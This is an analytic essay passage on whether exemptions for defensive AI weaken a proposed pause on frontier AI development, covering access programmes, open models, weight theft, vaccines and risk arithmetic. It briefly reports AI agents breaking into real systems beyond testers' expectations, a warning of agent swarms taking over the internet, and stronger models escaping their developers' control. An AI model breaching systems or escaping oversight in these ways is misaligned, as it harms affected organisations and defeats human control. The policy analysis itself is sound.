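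The exemption also makes it hard to choose a limit. If the limit is low enough for MAGIC to exceed safely, other countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that exceeding it is dangerous, MAGIC shouldn't exceed it either. Governments may also accept a ban on everyone more easily than a rule that lets one group build the technology and requires everyone else to trust that group.

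Whether the exemption looks safe depends on the alternative. Suppose each developer has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster with every new generation of models it builds. Five competing developers would create a risk of about 10% per generation, compared with 2% if only MAGIC were building. Over ten generations, MAGIC's risk would still add up to about 18%, which a complete halt would avoid.

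Its supporters can answer that MAGIC would not build the next generation without proof of safety. That condition is the best part of the proposal, but a separate body with its own experts should judge the proof and have the power to refuse permission. Miotti would let MAGIC set and revise the limit that applies to everyone else, while its own researchers would help decide whether their evidence justified going further. Those researchers would be under less commercial pressure than researchers at a company, but they would still want to continue their work.

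### The American exemption for open models

The Trump administration's August 2026 framework covers the models whose users are easiest to control. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework asks companies to submit leading closed American models, whose weights the developer keeps, for government testing before release. The framework exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download. Participation is voluntary, although executives told the newspaper that skipping the tests would be risky.

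*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework's text is not public, so the details come from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the review lasts 30 days, during which the models stay in high-security storage with detailed logs and fewer employees can use them. Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX.

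Open models help defenders because a small company can run one on its own machines without asking permission. A month's delay may also be harder on developers of open models than on other developers. An American rule has little effect on Chinese developers, who release many of the best open models. A source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and that "China doesn't care about that."

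Open models need testing before release more than closed ones do, because their developers can't fix or shut down copies that other people have downloaded. If a voluntary testing scheme exempts open models, the government may miss a dangerous one. The same exemption would do more damage in a pause, because a company could escape the restrictions by publishing its model's weights. A pause should therefore require approval before any open release.

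### Theft, insiders and gatekeepers

Approved users send requests to a model and receive answers, so they don't need copies of its weights. But the weights still have to be on the computers that run the model. A model with 10^12 parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief could then run it without the developer's classifiers. Because Fable and Mythos share a model, keeping Mythos from the public provides little protection if someone steals the weights behind Fable.

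A login is easier to steal and lets the thief use the model temporarily. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require logins that resist phishing.

Neither measure stops approved users from misusing the model. Suppose one user in 10,000 does so each year. If 200 organisations have 50 users each, there will be about one case a year, which investigators could examine closely. With 200,000 organisations of the same size, there will be about 1,000. Logs and narrower permissions would reduce the harm, but an investigator might not recognise an attack that looked like an ordinary security test until it was over.

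A few insiders can also defeat very strict security. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that a project with 130,000 workers can keep its secrets. It hid its purpose from most people, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist cleared to work on the bomb's design, passed details to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

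Keeping the group small reduces these risks but leaves most defenders out. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 partners, no more than one in a thousand of those who would need access. Large companies are more likely to be eligible, because an attack on their software affects more people, and they also have the staff to do the paperwork. A town's water company may be easier to attack and may have nobody to fill in the application.

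The Cyber Verification Program reduces this unfairness because individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer them in two days. They can't apply for Red Team Access, however, so a skilled independent researcher may be unable to check whether an attack works. Small defenders could also benefit indirectly, because a security company can use the model on a client's behalf and hand over only the results. This protects many organisations while giving access to few people.

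Whoever grants access also gains power over the security industry, because a security firm with the best model has an advantage over one without it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes this point about the two companies' programmes. Anthropic also sells its own tool for finding flaws, Claude Security, so it has a commercial interest in how it judges some firms. It may well judge them fairly, but a rejected firm has little way of knowing.

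Governments can use the same power. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A foreign hospital that relied on such a model could lose access because of American policy as well as its own conduct. A law exempting approved users from a pause should require published criteria, a right of appeal to a body that sells neither models nor security products, and, except in an emergency, notice before a defender loses access.

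### Access rules and the four test systems

The cancer-scan reader doesn't need an access rule. Checking the identity of every doctor who uses it would be too strict, and small clinics would bear most of the burden. An access rule could still help if the developer built the reader on a restricted general model. The developer would then be the approved user, and doctors could submit only scans.

Access rules suit biological design models well if developers keep the weights private. Many countries already license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, so officials could start with the lists of licence holders. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned a biology programme that would give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards in place. Such limits let a vaccine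 team do its work without giving it a tool for cyberattacks. An access rule would come too late for Evo 2, which anyone can already download.

The same approach would let defenders use an autonomous vulnerability finder while keeping it from many attackers. Approval should require the owner's consent and prompt reporting of flaws, as in the last section, and the logs would help inspectors check both. Anyone running the published systems from DARPA's contest would still need access to a good language model. Attackers could use an open one, so the rule will protect less as open models improve.

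An exemption for approved users is the first that fits a general frontier model offered only to vetted defenders, because it doesn't depend on the model's size or breadth. It is reasonable for a model that already exists if the developer can protect the weights and keep monitoring users. It is too loose to justify training a stronger model if the pause is meant to prevent loss of control, because that model could escape its developer before any approved defender used it.

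## Whether exemptions answer the objection that a pause costs us defences

The exemptions considered so far would let defenders keep much of the AI they use now, but hardly any would let a company train a stronger general model for them. Opponents of a pause argue that hospitals, power companies and software makers would therefore be less safe. Their objection combines four claims:

1. Attackers would keep dangerous AI during a pause, or gain it.
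2. Defenders would need AI more powerful than the pause allows in order to stop them.
3. The systems that a pause exempts could not do that work.
4. The lost protection would matter more than the danger avoided.

The objection depends on all four. An exemption mainly affects what the permitted systems can do, so it can't fix a pause that half the world ignores. An exemption may also be unnecessary where the slow part of a defence has little to do with AI.

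### Attackers and open models

Attackers would keep the dangerous models they have already downloaded, and open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average. The gap may be smaller in computer security. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, performed roughly as well as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in early research.

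Safeguards on such models give little protection because, as Lawfare points out, attackers can remove them. Leaving hacking material out of training works somewhat better, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at attacks without it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that malicious actors will soon have frontier models that find unknown flaws.

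### Who joins the pause

Whether attackers would also gain stronger AI depends on how many countries take part. Suppose the United States pauses alone for a year, while foreign developers start three months behind and keep up their usual pace. They draw level after three months and are nine months ahead by the end. If every major AI country pauses, attackers might still close the three-month gap by stealing a model or finding a cheaper way to train one, but they shouldn't get ahead unless they break the rule themselves.

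*Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute in August 2026, does not address this difference. It discusses the incident in which OpenAI's agents found a route into real systems that the testers had not foreseen and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Londoño thinks a well-staffed group of criminals could have done the same with a model somewhat behind the frontier, because attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labour. He concludes that defenders need frontier models to stay ahead, and that a pause would let attackers catch up.

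He is right about labour, so a pause on frontier models would not disarm criminals. But defenders can add labour too. A bank with a hundred engineers and last year's model may be safer than a bank with two engineers and the newest model. Attackers could overtake defenders only if someone keeps building better models for the attackers to use.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose distinguished the pause that advocates would choose from the one that governments would probably adopt, which she argued would not be international. Each country could gain a great deal by refusing to sign, or by signing and carrying on in secret. She expected illegal laboratories to rent computers abroad, the least cautious researchers to go to work for foreign companies, and governments outside the pause to use the chance to overtake the rest.

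The same worry was common in the wider debate that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarised one version, in which an American pause would leave the United States where it started, except that China would have caught up. The companies that cared most about safety would also be the most likely to obey. More recently the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, pointed out that the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, shortly after the Statement on Superintelligence appeared.

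Advocates of a pause accept much of this. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* concedes that national pauses might fail, and that a country outside the pause might then be the first to build artificial general intelligence, which would probably be bad. PauseAI still wants individual countries, above all the United States, to start now, but it doesn't expect any of them to hold back for long on its own. It therefore proposes a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign. The treaty would stop new offensive models as well as new defensive ones, because both need the same training runs.

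Others would make an early pause conditional on what rivals do. Lifland wants the United States to pause first and negotiate with China afterwards. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a similar plan for a single company, which would stop its frontier training and resume if nobody followed. He admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

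Under either plan, attackers could gain on defenders for months, but probably not for years. Häggström thinks a company should stop even without this protection, because he believes anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

A worldwide pause may be less far-fetched than Belrose thought. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that purely selfish countries could agree to one if they expected to lose more from an uncontrolled superintelligence than they would gain from supremacy. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and thinks it has an even chance, for an expected gain of 50. If it also thinks racing carries a 10% risk of producing an uncontrollable system, it should prefer a joint halt when it rates the harm from such a system above 500. Halting alone is less attractive, because the rival could still build an uncontrollable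 system.

A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire (guest post)*, an October 2023 republication of Belrose's essay, wrote that the crux was whether other countries would join. That seems right for the claim about attackers, but in a note added to the original essay, Belrose explained that she would oppose even a worldwide pause, because the global authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Exemptions make that problem slightly worse, since inspectors have to look more closely at what each laboratory is doing.

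### How much defenders need stronger AI

Stronger models help defenders, as Mozilla's work on Firefox showed. A defender whose model is a generation behind the attacker's will miss flaws that the attacker can find.

Defenders therefore need to match attackers, which is a weaker requirement than having ever better AI. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that this might be enough. Attackers will find many flaws if only they have an excellent bug finder, but if everyone has one, developers can run it on their own code before release and fix whatever it finds, so attackers with the same tool find nothing new. Buterin acknowledges that many security experts are less optimistic than he is.

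A pause could even help defenders reach that point. For example, if existing models could find 1,000 serious flaws in a country's essential software and maintainers fixed 40 a month, 40 would remain after two years if no better model appeared. If a new model arrived every six months and found 500 more each time, the backlog would grow to 2,040 over the same period, and attackers with the new models could find those flaws too.

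The example leaves out two things that could change the result. Programmers keep writing code with new flaws, so the backlog would never quite clear. A stronger model might also speed up repairs, and if maintainers could fix 84 flaws a month, they would keep pace without a pause. Repairs have been slow so far, at least in the open-source software that Anthropic scanned for Project Glasswing.

Installing patches can take longer than writing them. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. The WannaCry attack used that flaw 59 days later and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. A better AI model would not have helped those trusts much, because many of their computers lacked a patch that already existed.

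#### Vaccines and clean air

Designing a vaccine can also take much less time than getting it authorised. Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days later. Testing, manufacturing and review took up nearly all of that time, so a model that produced a perfect design in a second would have saved only two days.

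This doesn't hold for every disease. Researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine for about four decades without finding a design that works. A stronger model might find one, so a pause could do a lot of harm there. Better predictions might also shorten trials by ruling out candidates that would fail. The claim that defenders need stronger AI is therefore much more plausible for old, difficult diseases than for a new virus of a familiar kind.

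Some biological defences hardly need AI at all. Buterin lists air filters, ventilation, ultraviolet lamps and sensors that detect infection quickly. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, early warnings to infected people by 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5. If the effects multiply, the total is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so dividing by 18 would bring the number to one or less, and outbreaks would die out. These are rough guesses. If the combined factor were only 9, measles would still spread, but the original strain of COVID-19, which infected around 3 people per case, would not.

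People would have to install all this equipment. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion of Buterin's essay, objected that societies don't usually build defences in advance, and that even COVID-19 did not lead to massive investment in them. This objection weakens the cases for and against a pause equally. Governments might waste the time a pause gained, but a government that won't buy air filters now may not buy whatever a stronger model invents either.

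#### Defending against other AI

Amodei also wants strong AI for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and he expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for this. As Bengio and colleagues warned, a weak guardrail can't constrain a much stronger agent. Software patches and air filters would not replace a strong guardrail.

Yet defenders need a stronger guardrail because developers build stronger agents. If careless developers keep building them, defenders will have to strengthen their guardrails too. If the pause also stops those developers, a guardrail that can handle existing agents is enough. Amodei doubts that a pause could stop them, and his proposal for a slower pace leaves careful companies free to keep building.

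### What exempt systems can do

How much protection remains depends largely on whether the pause exempts models already in use. The MIRI draft exempts them, but Miotti's treaty would ban the strongest ones. The table describes a pause that stops only new frontier training and lets defenders use both existing models and new narrow ones.

| Defensive task | What exempt AI can do | What a stronger model might add | Main cause of delay |
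|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing known flaws | Write and test patches | More reliable patches | Review and installation |
| Finding unknown flaws | Find very many | Flaws that current models miss | Checking and fixing what the model finds |
| Vaccine for a new virus of a familiar kind | Help with the design | Perhaps shorter trials | Testing and manufacturing |
| Vaccine for HIV | Suggest candidates | Perhaps a design that works | Lack of such a design |
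| Cleaner indoor air | Help to plan and monitor equipment | Cheaper equipment | Cost and installation |
| Restraining a stronger AI system | Probably little | A guardrail that can keep up | Lack of a strong enough guardrail |

Exempt systems can do most of the defensive work in three of these rows. They are least effective against HIV and against AI stronger than themselves. They can find many unknown software flaws, but this protects people only as long as attackers don't have better systems.

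Critics of a pause sometimes count work that would be exempt among its losses. Londoño praises the AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, which he thinks could be used against drug-resistant infections, and says a pause would stop such breakthroughs. King and colleagues designed those viruses with Evo models. Training even the larger Evo 2 took less than a quarter of the 10^25 operations that would trigger the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, so that pause would not have covered their work. But the bill's separate ban on systems that could help design biological weapons might have covered it, so Londoño's worry applies better to that provision.

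An exemption also protects only the people who can use it. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* points out that restricted access already leaves out many small organisations. A pause would make this worse for them, because they could no longer count on a better model reaching the open market a few months later.

#### Research on making AI safe

Belrose argued that researchers need powerful models to learn how to align AI, or make it reliably do what people want. A pause would have confined them to models like GPT-4, which she thought were already fairly well aligned. She described the years before 2020 as an accidental pause, when researchers had no general models to study and produced theories that proved to be of little use.

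Three years later this is less of a problem, because researchers now have much stronger models. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares aligning those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, an exemption for research on existing models would preserve most of what Belrose feared losing, at least for the first few years.

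Irving's plan depends on the same kind of work. The company that paused would keep its staff and move them to alignment and products. Some of those products could be security tools, so defenders might get better software from a model that was no longer improving.

### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin gives a broader answer to the conflict between a pause and defence, which he calls decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that people should speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, as long as these don't concentrate power in a few hands. Examples include vaccines that local laboratories can make and software with a mathematical proof of its security. He prefers helping possible victims protect themselves to hunting down every possible attacker.

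Government spending on defences could replace an exemption for defensive AI in some cases. A government can pay for air filters, secure software and faster vaccine trials during a pause, and hardly any of that spending requires someone to decide whether a frontier model is defensive. Buterin would also make the owners of equipment liable if an AI system took it over to cause a catastrophe, which would give a power company, for example, a reason to install security patches on time.

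Critics told him that such defences would take decades and that superintelligence might arrive in a few years, so somebody had to slow the dangerous work too. He found this the most compelling argument against his earlier writing. If liability were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

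The mechanism would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week the hardware needs signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
3. If any of the three refuses to sign, all the industrial hardware stops.

The signatures would not identify particular machines, so the three bodies could not keep one data centre running and shut down another. Buterin wants this restriction because it would make exemptions technically difficult. He expects a pause that relies on legal orders to accumulate exemptions, starting with the military.

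Unlike most proposals in this debate, his design has no exemption for medicine or security, and it stops people from running models as well as training them. A hospital that ran its scan reader in a large data centre could lose it in the same week that a company had to stop training a frontier model. A scan reader on an ordinary computer would keep working. Attackers could also keep running small open models on modest hardware, even though defenders who rent the best models would lose access to them.

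That might be worth accepting for a year or two at a moment of great danger, particularly if hospitals and security teams had prepared, but it would be a poor design for a ten-year pause. Buterin himself treats it as a stopgap, because he expects that work needing a supercomputer now will run on a laptop in about five years.

Buterin is just as wary of giving safety-minded companies special treatment. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) criticises a plan that the writer Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which careful AI companies race ahead of the rest, pause at the last moment and use their lead to make one system safe. Buterin thinks this is the usual argument for racing, since every competitor believes it is the good one. Exempting a frontier training run because a trustworthy company wants to build defences relies on much the same reasoning.

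### Lost protection and avoided danger

Even if attackers keep some dangerous AI and defenders lose some defences, the objection fails if the pause prevents a greater harm. On that point, people disagree mainly about how dangerous frontier AI is, and exemptions do little to settle that question.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Imagine that a one-year pause costs a million lives through later medicines and weaker defences. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than

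1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% needs to believe only that the pause removes a small fraction of it. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible will count only the million deaths.

Häggström is firmly in the first group. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He reads Amodei's first essay as proposing to slow to about 50, and the second as suggesting that the real figure is closer to 85. He thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car. In this picture, a delayed medicine or a missed software flaw hardly matters, because passengers who go over the edge can't benefit from the medicine or the fix.

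Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His own account of the danger makes the third reason harder to accept. In September he wrote that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly as the one in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A defender has to weigh that possibility against the benefit of having a stronger model to find flaws.

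Belrose disputes the calculation for a different reason, because she thinks a pause would increase the danger. If chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it would be 16 times as high after ten years and 256 times as high after twenty. Developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended, with little time to notice and correct mistakes. She thinks most of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such leaps.

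Belrose's warning applies best to a long pause that ignores hardware and ends all at once. PauseAI now suggests limits on improving chips, and the MIRI draft includes them, so a pause on those terms would build up less unused computing power. Belrose argues that governments are unlikely to end a pause gradually, because foreign competitors and domestic politics will push them to hurry. That seems likely if only a few countries pause, but less likely under a treaty that includes the main competitors.

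The length of a pause matters for defence. Scher and colleagues say that leaders should weigh the risks and benefits separately for pauses of different lengths. In the first year, defenders would lose little because they would still have a backlog of flaws to fix and many uses of existing models to try. By the tenth year, they might have exhausted what those models could do, while people were still dying of diseases that a stronger model might have cured. Scher and colleagues hope that their limits on research will do negligible damage outside AI, which is more plausible for the early years of a pause than the later ones.

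### General work under a defensive label

People who favour a pause worry that exemptions will grow until little of it remains, because almost any improvement to a general model helps somebody's defences. A company can describe better programming as help with patches, longer planning as help with responding to break-ins, and a larger model as a better guardrail. Each description may be true, but the company will still have built the system the pause was meant to prevent.

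Belrose predicted in 2023 that laboratories operating legally would exploit the definition of a frontier model, for instance by using fewer parameters than GPT-4 more efficiently. A defensive exemption is easier to exploit, because a company can leave its model unchanged and describe it as defensive on the application form. Past weapons treaties gave similar cover to forbidden programmes. Officials could guard against this by approving each project, but Belrose expected such approval to slow safety research just as drug regulation slows medicine.

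An exemption can be so broad that a pause would work better without any. This is most likely under the following conditions:

- **The exempt work improves general ability.** A tool that repairs one hospital's network leaves the frontier where it was. A new general model for defenders moves it forward for everyone who later copies, steals or imitates that model.
- **Honest companies lose by being honest.** If a company that calls its work general has to stop, and a rival that calls the same work defensive may continue, the pause rewards the less scrupulous of the two.
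- **Other countries can't tell the work from cheating.** A rival that sees large training runs continue under a security label may leave the agreement, and attackers in that country will then get stronger models.

The conditions reinforce one another. Suppose a strict pause would last 24 months and has a 90% chance of keeping a rival country in. If the pause gains nothing once the rival leaves, the expected delay is 0.9 × 24 = 21.6 months. A broad exemption that let general research continue at 40% of its former speed would reduce the gain to 14.4 months even if the rival stayed. If the continuing work also lowered the chance of the rival staying to 50%, the expected delay would fall to 7.2 months. The exemption would then have to produce defences worth more than the 14.4 months of expected delay lost.

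Such an exemption can be worse than no pause. Careful companies might stop while others continue under the exemption, and the public might believe the danger has passed.

An exemption for armed forces would probably meet all three conditions. Buterin considers actors close to the military the main source of risk. He expects them to press for exemptions and says governments must refuse, because progress confined to the military could make the world more dangerous than before. Military secrecy also doesn't reliably keep offensive tools from criminals. The WannaCry attackers spread their software with a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of.
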